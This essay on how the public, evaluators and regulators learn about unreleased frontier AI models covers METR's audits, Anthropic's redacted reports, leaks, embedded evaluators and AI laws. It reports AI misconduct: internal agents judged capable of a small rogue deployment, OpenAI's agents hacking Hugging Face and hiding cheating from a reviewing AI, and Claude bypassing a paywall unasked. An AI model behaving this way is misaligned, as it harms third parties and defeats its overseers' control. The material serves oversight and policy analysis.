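| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules the model proposed | 10 | 2,000 |
| Molecules that worked | 8 | 8 |
| Success rate of the model | 80% | 0.4% |
| Cost of testing at $2,000 each | $20,000 | $4 million |
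| Molecules the buyer receives | 8 | 8 |

Supplier A has a far better model than supplier B, but the buyer sees the same eight molecules from either. Supplier B has to make and test 200 times as many candidates, so its price and speed might reveal that its model is worse. But B could match A's prices by accepting a loss on its first contracts. The buyer also can't tell how much the supplier's chemists contributed.

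The same holds for software. If a firm with ten employees delivers in a week what used to take a hundred programmers a year, its customers can infer that it has a very capable model. They can read the code and find its mistakes. But they see only the version the firm chose to deliver, and they can't test whether the model would help with a cyberattack or find out whether it lied to its supervisors while writing the code.

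A client can learn more from repeated dealings with a company than from a single purchase. XTX offers prices directly to clients as well as trading on exchanges, so a client could record the market price a minute after each of its trades with XTX. If the price had moved in XTX's favour after 55 percent of 10,000 trades, that would be far too often to be chance. The client would have good evidence that XTX can predict short-term prices, but would still not know how it does so.

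Buyers of such products can tell that the model is at least capable enough to have made them, much as mathematicians can from a proof written by an unreleased model. They learn little about how often the model fails or how it behaves when nobody has selected its output. If a company switched from selling access to selling products, it would keep its customers, but they would lose most of their current ability to learn about the model.

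### A company with no product

Safe Superintelligence has even less to show outsiders. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, intending to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. It raised $1 billion that September and another $2 billion in April 2025, at a reported valuation of $32 billion. It released no models, test results or research papers in its first year and a half.

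In that time, the public learned about the company mostly from people who had dealings with it. Investors and journalists reported its valuation. Google announced that it would provide the company with chips, and Gross left in the summer of 2025 for Meta, which had reportedly tried to buy the firm. None of this shows whether the research was going well. Arrow's paradox applies to investors too, but they are few and can sign confidentiality agreements.

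Sutskever has since weakened the original plan. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said the company might release something earlier, for two reasons. Building superintelligence could take a long time, and he thinks powerful AI should be out in the world because people find it hard to imagine from a description and need to be shown it. Sutskever, whose company has no product, thus accepted part of the case for release for reasons unrelated to revenue.

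### Surveys of industrial secrecy

Manufacturers have long faced a similar choice between selling a product, which a competitor can take apart, and using a better process inside their own factories. In two large surveys, American companies reported how well secrecy protects products and processes.

In *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (1987), Richard Levin, Alvin Klevorick, Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter asked 650 research managers to rate ways of protecting an innovation on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). In *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000), Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh used a 1994 survey that asked 1,478 manufacturing research laboratories for what share of their innovations each method had been effective.

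| Method | Products, 1987 (1 to 7) | Processes, 1987 (1 to 7) | Products, 2000 (share) | Processes, 2000 (share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 3.57 | 4.31 | 51.0% | 50.6% |
| Patents that prevent copying | 4.33 | 3.52 | 34.8% | 23.3% |
| Being first | 5.41 | 5.11 | 52.8% | 38.4% |

(The 2000 survey asked about patents in general.)

The first survey supports the claim that selling makes things visible. Managers thought that secrecy worked better for processes than for products, and that taking apart a rival's product was a better way to learn about new products than about new processes. In the second survey, secrecy protected products and processes about equally, roughly half of each. It had an advantage for processes only relative to other methods, since it was the most effective method for processes, clearly ahead of being first, while for products the two were almost level.

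The scores come from different scales and samples, so they don't prove that secrecy became more effective for products. One possible explanation for the later result is that a company can keep a product secret until it goes on sale, and being first may then protect it for a while. Frontier developers similarly keep models secret during the release lag.

Both surveys are old, cover manufacturing, and measure protection against competitors rather than what the public knows. Still, they help explain why AI sellers can keep so much hidden. A customer who buys a machine can open it, but a customer who uses a model through an API can't inspect the model, just as they couldn't inspect a process inside a factory. Selling access therefore exposes a model less than selling most physical products exposes their design.

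### DeepSeek's choice to publish

DeepSeek shows that a company can be open about its AI without needing revenue from selling it. Liang Wenfeng, a founder of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, set it up in 2023 with the fund's money. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 on several tests, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and resell it. It also published a paper on its training methods and let users read R1's raw reasoning, while OpenAI was hiding o1's at the time.

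After DeepSeek released R1's weights, anyone with enough computing power had white-box access to the model, which OpenAI did not give its customers for o1. This openness also lasts longer, because a seller can withdraw a model from its API, but DeepSeek can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

DeepSeek also sells cheap access to its models through an API, so it is only a partial counterexample. But selling access doesn't explain why it gave away the weights, since anyone can use them to compete with its API. Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that open source was more a matter of culture than of business, and that it helped attract talented people. Like XTX when it advertises its GPUs, DeepSeek had reasons to be open that didn't depend on customers.

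DeepSeek was also only partly open. It didn't publish its training data, and it scored 32 out of 100 on the 2025 transparency index, three points below OpenAI. The index gives credit for documents, but outsiders can also use the published weights to run experiments that documents can't replace.

High-Flyer's founder released general models but never published the ones the firm trades with, probably because a trading model loses its value when others copy it, while a general model can bring its maker recognition and recruits even when it is free. How much an owner would lose by sharing a model may therefore predict openness better than whether the owner has customers. A developer that used a frontier model to trade, or to get ahead in AI research, would also have a lot to lose by sharing it.

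### How far the comparison with frontier developers goes

DeepSeek also shows that a trading firm can be close to becoming an AI developer. By 2022 High-Flyer had about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips, and DeepSeek used 2,048 chips to train V3, the model on which it built R1. XTX says it has more than 12 times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3. Outsiders could have learned from a count of High-Flyer's chips that it was able to train a large model, but not that it would.

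The frontier has since become much more expensive. Jane Street's $19 billion in cloud contracts is large for a trading firm, but Anthropic's commitments for computing power are about 40 times as large. A frontier model built for in-house use would probably leave more visible evidence, such as chip orders, buildings and power lines, than anything a trading firm has built so far.

Trading models also differ from frontier models in what they can do. A program that forecasts share prices may be excellent at that but unable to write a paragraph, let alone break into a computer. Its faults mostly cost money, and consultants could work out how much each AXA Rosenberg client had lost. Nobody could calculate the damage from a frontier model's hidden aim in that way, and it might not cause poor returns that would make anyone suspicious.

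AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma also had clients they owed an explanation. A company that used a frontier model only for its own profit would have no such clients, so it could discover a serious fault, fix it and tell nobody. Exchanges record a trading firm's orders, but a company that uses its best model to design the next one may leave a record only on its own computers.

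## What reports, evaluators and leaks reveal about unsold models

Outsiders can learn something about a model that only its developer uses if the company publishes figures or gives outside evaluators access, or if an employee talks to a reporter. All of this happened at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, so it is possible to compare what outsiders learned this way with what customers learn by using a product.

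### METR's pilot with four companies

Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were running internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company let the evaluators use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the company was progressing. METR designed the exercise to run at intervals, whether or not a company is about to release anything, so it can cover a model that never goes on sale.

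METR wanted to know whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It considered what harmful actions the agents could take, whether they might try, and whether the safeguards would stop them. Some of the evidence on safeguards came from METR researcher David Rein, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. Charnock and colleagues report that he found several new weaknesses.

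METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have made it highly robust against a company's security measures. It expected the agents to get substantially better at this within months. No customer could have made this assessment, because it depends on what permissions the agents have inside the company and how the company monitors them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, which suggests that METR was right to be concerned.

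The companies had no right to approve METR's public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But any of them could have left without explanation before approving the release of its information. Readers therefore can't tell from the report's list of four companies whether a fifth joined and then left after an alarming result.

The companies could also redact or anonymise unpublished information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Readers therefore can't learn which of the four had the weakest monitoring. When models are on sale, anyone can run the same test on rival products and publish a ranking.

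### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's next large study examined only how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team put in about as much work as two and a half full-time employees over eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free.

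Lorica notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The results therefore depend heavily on data Anthropic collected about itself.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. At 1.3 times the old rate, a year of work produces what used to take about 16 months, and at 3 times, what used to take three years.

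METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but called that figure substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, AI would have added 0.8 times the old pace, so without AI the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

The result surprised people who already had access to every model on sale. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But documents released with products had already revealed part of the acceleration. Mowshowitz points out that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier, and that a card for one of Anthropic's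 Haiku models had put it at about 1.7. Adding the internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. METR's access mattered more for establishing what caused the acceleration and for having an outsider examine the data.

### The evidence that readers can't see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions about risk and disclose the redactions. It also listed the subjects of the missing evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more Anthropic gets from the same computing power) and details of what might slow research down.

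Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is plausible, since a rival could save months by learning which research methods had worked. But the explanation could also be true of information that would embarrass Anthropic, and readers can't tell whether any of that was removed.

METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Other experts might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence, so readers lose more by relying on METR's summary than they would if the evidence were clear.

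Members of the British parliament have tried to see more of the report. On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about it. The company's head of UK and Ireland, White, replied on December 4 that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information (White, 2026). White accepted that withholding the material "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

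Six weeks before METR's report came out, one of its researchers, writing in a personal capacity, argued for a stricter standard. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wrote that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own view. Nobody yet has a settled method for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI, so an evaluator's verdict has no established science behind it. Publishing the evidence also lets readers judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

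Cotra acknowledges that evaluators will always have to leave out some trade secrets. Cotra thinks the report on the Hugging Face attack came close to the standard because a careful reader could interpret the events about as well as its authors could. Evidence about an attack may be easier to publish than evidence about research methods, since a rival learns little about how to build a better model from a log of agents breaking into a website.

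### Two versions of one risk report

Anthropic also publishes its own assessments of how dangerous its models are, and METR has reviewed several of them. The August 2026 edition covers the period to July 15. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes it as 186 pages of mostly new material, including alarming facts that Anthropic didn't have to disclose.

Customers could not have discovered the main revelations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed a model, called Model 2, that it has no plans to release. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low. The filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had been off in contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026, while the filters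 in the product could have worked perfectly.

METR had also read a private version of the report, which differed from the public one on how much AI was speeding up research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

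A factor of two matters because Anthropic treats it as a warning threshold. Cotra says the company's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as at least twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, provided AI is plausibly the cause of the speedup. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with METR's later range of 1.3 to 3, so it couldn't show which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. The public wording was consistent with the company's best guess, but readers couldn't tell how close that guess was to the threshold or how unsure Anthropic was.

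METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

METR had been more critical of Anthropic's February report, which argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found in May that the evidence didn't adequately support this claim. The argument used a small staff survey, and the summary of the results counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 went on sale, including its own tests and the lack of public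 reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

A lack of reports that a model can automate research is informative only if many people have tried the model. Thousands of companies could have used Opus 4.6 to automate research and would probably have told someone if it had worked. Selling the model therefore provided evidence that an evaluator with privileged access needed. Nobody outside Anthropic could try to automate research with Model 2, so the lack of public reports about it is no evidence of what it can do.

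### Figures that companies volunteer

Companies also publish, without an evaluator, figures about the use of AI in their own research. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that the public needs to know how the most capable systems are driving research inside the company, as well as about particular risks and incidents. It also announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

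A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, highlights how uneven the results were. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing complex code for running models.

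The failures make the figures more believable than a list of successes would, but they also suit OpenAI. A company that wants to keep building automated researchers benefits if people believe humans are still central to the work. Outsiders can set similar tasks for a model on sale, as Epoch AI has done with its own work, but they can't check how OpenAI chose and graded its tasks.

Even an accurate figure can mislead if it is the only one reported. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic reported a fourfold average productivity gain among staff using Claude Mythos Preview. METR later estimated that research was moving about twice as fast as before, though a reader who saw only Anthropic's figure might infer that it was moving four times as fast. Staff may have overestimated the gain, or they may have been faster at some tasks while other work held them back.

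Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic published its own figures for each and said that outside evaluators would monitor measures like these. But Bot Mutiny reports that during METR's autumn study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR hadn't yet reached any conclusion on the subject.

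OpenAI and Anthropic have also begun to publish perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the word that actually comes next at position *i*, then over *N* words

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N), and perplexity = e^loss.

Suppose a model predicts four words of a text in turn and gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The loss is about 1.04 and the perplexity is about 2.8, so on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.8 equally likely words. A better model that gives each correct word a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Real models work with tokens, but the calculation is the same.

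Customers can't calculate perplexity figures like these themselves, because they use the finished model, after a second stage of training has changed its behaviour, and many APIs don't return the probabilities needed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures back to GPT-3.5 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki acknowledging that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress, but arguing that the need for shared safety measures outweighs this.

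Anthropic followed on December 4, when Kaplan (2026) published its curve "in kind" in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and wrote that labs rarely share such data. One company's disclosure thus led a competitor to disclose too, which IBM's high transparency scores had not done. The same day, Anthropic refused to give Byrne's committee the evidence missing from METR's report.

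Kaplan also warned that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to game if it became the basis for limits. It doesn't account for the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems, write code and be honest with users. A low perplexity shows that the company has built a strong predictor of text, but not whether the finished model deceives the people it works for.

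### What developers could disclose routinely

Companies now choose which figures to publish and when. Charnock and colleagues propose a standard list of questions about every model that does privileged work inside a developer, whether or not it is on sale. Their list has four categories:

| Category | Examples of what a developer would disclose | What is already public |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the model relates to those on sale; its scores on tests of AI research; internal models' share of the computing power used to run AI | METR's scores for unreleased Anthropic models |
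| Usage | The model's tasks; how long it works without human direction; how many changes to the training process an expert reviews | OpenAI's success rates for its agents |
| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors the model; whether it has tested if the model can fool the monitors | Rein's finding of weaknesses at Anthropic |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; how many employees have access; what happens after worrying behaviour | Anthropic's statement that staff used Mythos widely |

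Each kind of disclosure has risks. Disclosing the share of computing power that goes to internal models could reveal a company's strategy, and competitors who saw that share rise might speed up their own automated research. Describing how staff use a model could give away a valuable technique. If a company admits that agents work for days with little supervision, it may attract critics or regulators. Details about monitoring could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it.

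Charnock and colleagues think companies can deal with most of these risks by publishing summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties. A company could tell an auditor about a new model family immediately and the public after a short delay. They accept that this can't remove the risk to a company's reputation, but argue that finding dangerous practices early is in the company's interest.

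Anthropic's August report shows a weakness in this approach. The company gave the public a summary and METR the details, much as Charnock and colleagues recommend, but the summary left out how close Anthropic thought it was to its own threshold. Charnock and colleagues ask for more specific answers than "not yet by a factor of 2", and those would help. Someone who has seen the details also needs to be free to tell the public when a summary misleads, as METR did here.

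To limit the burden of testing, companies would report benchmark scores after each major model update or every 90 days, whichever came first. At the current pace METR estimates for Anthropic, its models gain about seven points on the company's capabilities index in 90 days. That is more than the average gap in 2026 between the models its staff used and those on sale, so how useful the reports are would depend largely on what a company counts as a major update.

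### When employees talk to the press

Reporters can learn about a company's internal models without its consent. In March 2026 a leak revealed that Anthropic was testing Mythos Preview, which it had not yet announced. In November more than two dozen sources told Axios about their fears over unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies could not redact what these sources said, whereas the pilot's terms let companies redact information before METR published it.

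Press reports can also lead a company to confirm an incident. Bot Mutiny cites an Axios report that Claude had got around a paywall to obtain vote counts from the US state of Georgia while working on a statistics project inside Anthropic. Nobody had asked it to. Anthropic confirmed this and said the model had not accessed any individual voter's records. After such a confirmation, readers no longer have to rely only on the source's honesty.

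Most leaks are harder to check because an anonymous employee usually can't hand over the model or the logs. Employees also see only part of the company, and accounts from two dozen people who heard about the same test from one another are weaker evidence than two dozen separate observations.

Leaks can still help the public decide what to investigate. Mowshowitz points out that insiders had been warning publicly about fast progress long before METR's report, and sees no reason why their unpublished evidence should have surprised anyone. METR's study gave the public a reason to take those warnings more seriously, because outsiders had examined the company's data.

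Employees could also leak information about a firm that sells no access. But the firm can make leaks less likely by letting fewer people see how its model works, as AXA Rosenberg did.

### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

A visiting evaluator sees what the company has prepared for the visit. In September, Amodei (2026) promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to give outside evaluators permanent access close to an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

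Anthropic began with METR in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that METR will publish its risk assessment results. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic argues that evaluators can examine material that it can't publish because criminals or competitors could use it.

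METR and Redwood Research have found problems at OpenAI that customers couldn't have tested for. Bot Mutiny lists a three-week exercise in which they found weaknesses in the system OpenAI used, up to July 21, to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that such ties would probably disqualify a financial auditor. During the autumn study, one member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed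 this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

The small number of evaluators is a practical problem too. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after the incidents in July. Six people each reading 100 transcripts a day would need about 2,200 years to read them all. Evaluators therefore have to use samples or have AI models do most of the searching, and Anthropic's own AI monitors failed to flag one of the incidents.

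Adding evaluators would create other risks, because each organisation that holds a company's secrets is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys in March and had tried and failed to reach its internal data in May. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

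The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement dated September 29, 2026, may spread outside checks to more companies. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. According to Reuters, the White House said on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they have common standards. Neither the Accord's list nor METR's pilot includes a trading firm or Safe Superintelligence. A firm that keeps its AI in-house has less to gain from outside checks than the companies that have accepted them, which already have large businesses with customers to reassure.

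Amodei's comparison with banking also omits that Anthropic could end METR's access after an unwelcome report, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists embedded evaluators among the five elements that Amodei now wants in legislation. Such legislation could make evaluators' access less dependent on companies' consent.

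Until then, evaluators can see far more than customers but have less freedom to publish what they find. A customer who gets a deceptive answer from Claude can post the conversation the same day, and thousands of others can try to reproduce it. An evaluator inside Anthropic may be able to read the model's private reasoning and find out what led to the answer, but only while the company allows access, and the company may remove the evidence from the published report.

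## Legal duties that begin with a sale, and those that do not

Unlike an embedded evaluator's access, a legal duty doesn't depend on the company's consent, so the law could in principle inform outsiders about models they can't buy. But Kwon and Casper argue that AI law has inherited assumptions from product regulation, including that duties begin when a product reaches the market. What the public learns about an unsold model therefore depends on which act triggers each duty, and on whether the company must report to the public or only to a regulator.

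### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review. It covers general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), any company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has more duties.

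| Document | What triggers it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Giving a third party a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| Safety framework | Being a large frontier developer | The public |
| Summary of risk assessments on internal use | Being a large frontier developer | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Critical safety incident report | Discovering such an incident | The same office, in confidence |

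Only the transparency report depends on releasing a model. Under the law, a company "deploys" a model when it makes it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The third party doesn't have to pay, and the company doesn't have to serve everyone. Project Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview on their own software, so gated access seems to count as deployment. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count. The law doesn't define "third party", so it is unclear whether a company could lend a model to a sister company without publishing anything.

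In early 2025, Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts and found that "deploy" could usually be read more broadly than commercial release. California's law defines the word in a way that excludes this broader reading, and covers internal use in separate clauses.

A smaller developer's transparency report has to give little more than the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Catastrophic risk means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An analysis for the California State Assembly notes that the law sets no specific standards for these disclosures and requires developers only to explain whether and how they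 deal with such risks.

The safety framework must describe how the company manages risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The public can therefore read the company's policy on in-house models without learning which models it has or how they behave. Summaries of the internal-use assessments could include that information, but according to the Assembly analysis, amendments replaced public disclosure of the assessments with confidential summaries to the state. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the emergency office must publish anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed.

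### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, copies most of California's law, including tying public reports to release and having large developers send confidential summaries on internal use. Kwon and Casper note two improvements. Companies must report critical incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and large frontier developers must register with the state before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. But New York gives employees no whistleblower protection equivalent to California's. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so companies have not yet had to file anything under it.

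Illinois followed in mid-2026. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three states' laws as nearly identical, except that Illinois requires large developers to undergo an independent audit. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

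These state laws may not last in their present form. The federal government has actively opposed state rules for frontier AI (CSIS, *Toward a Federal Framework*), and KPMG (2026) warned in August that a presidential order could lead to challenges to some of them.

The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to disclose much more to the government than the state laws do. The Department of Energy could demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. This would give officials white-box access that no customer gets, though the public would not see the material. Developers would have to cooperate whether or not they release a model. However, the penalty that Kwon and Casper identify is a ban on deployment, which the bill defines as giving access to someone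 outside the developer, so it would matter only to a company that wants to release its model.

### Two triggers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between placing a model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time, and putting a system into service, which includes supplying it for the company's "own use".

A provider that places a general-purpose model on the market must publish a summary of the model's training data, inform businesses that build on the model, and keep technical documentation for regulators. Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties, such as testing and reporting serious incidents. Under the act, a model is presumed to be in this group once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

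The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, spells out these duties. A signatory sends the EU's AI Office a detailed Model Report when it places a model with systemic risk on the market, but the public gets at most a summarised version.

The act's reach is less clear if the company never sells the model. Kwon and Casper point to Recital 97, part of the act's explanatory preamble, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Giving a model tools and access to company servers would normally create such a system, so they conclude that the act covers most models in serious internal use. Under the same recital, models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others are exempt, but models with systemic risk should always meet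 their obligations. A frontier developer therefore couldn't easily rely on the exemption.

Yet Kwon and Casper also expect regulators to receive only a high-level framework and incident reports for internal systems, because the detailed Model Report is due when a model goes on the market. This is hard to reconcile with the reading that internal use legally counts as placing a model on the market, since the detailed report should then be due as well. Kwon and Casper describe the key boundaries as untested.

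Whether the EU's AI Act applies also depends on where the model is used. A company that lets engineers in Dublin use its model has probably put it into service in the EU. If only its staff in San Francisco use it, the act may still apply if the results are used in Europe, but the case is weaker. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $50 billion in turnover could be fined up to $1.5 billion. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, gives that state's maximum penalty as $1 million per violation.

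### A hack that California's law didn't cover

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was an early test of SB 53, because OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved. At a hearing on August 10, 2026, a state homeland security official said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

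- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- deception by a model to defeat its developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

No injuries were reported in the Hugging Face attack, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could plausibly apply. That clause excludes deception during a test "designed to elicit" it. OpenAI's agents hid their cheating from the AI they expected to review them during a hacking test, and it isn't obvious that such a test is designed to elicit deception. The official also spoke before the outside investigators published what they had found in the agents' messages. A lawyer could still argue that OpenAI should have filed a report.

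In any case, the public would have learned nothing from a report to the state under SB 53, because it would have been confidential. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on July 20 and announced its role the next day. It would have had until August 4 to file the report.

Mission Local reports that the law didn't cover the later incidents at Anthropic and Meta either. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the state's portal for the confidential reports, but the public can't see which companies have used it. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack.

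The incident created pressure to tighten the law. Even OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a "kill switch" of the kind he had rejected in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Bonta and a state senator have since introduced a bill with "speed limits" for AI development (CBS News, 2026, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*), but it is only a proposal.

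### Three gaps for systems nobody sells

Kwon and Casper found three gaps in how the law handled internal systems as of January 2026. Later changes have narrowed some of them.

California and New York require large developers to review their risk assessments before they deploy a model or use it "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". It could refer to the number of employees using the model, the hours of use, or how much the company relies on the results. Kwon and Casper suggest applying the duty when a system does certain kinds of work, such as work the company depends on, or when the computing power used to run it passes a set limit. The work a system does is a better guide to risk, but regulators could check computing power more easily.

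California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to several definitions by January 1, 2027, including those of "frontier model" and the two kinds of developer, but "extensively" is not on the list. That word's ambiguity matters less than it might because companies must send confidential summaries of any assessment of risk from internal use, extensive or not. But this duty doesn't help if a company has made no assessment.

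A product usually has a release date, which gives regulators a time to ask for a report. But a company can retrain an in-house model every night and gradually give it more tools and permissions. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and changes daily in February. By March its abilities may be quite different, though no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure under the company's own criteria.

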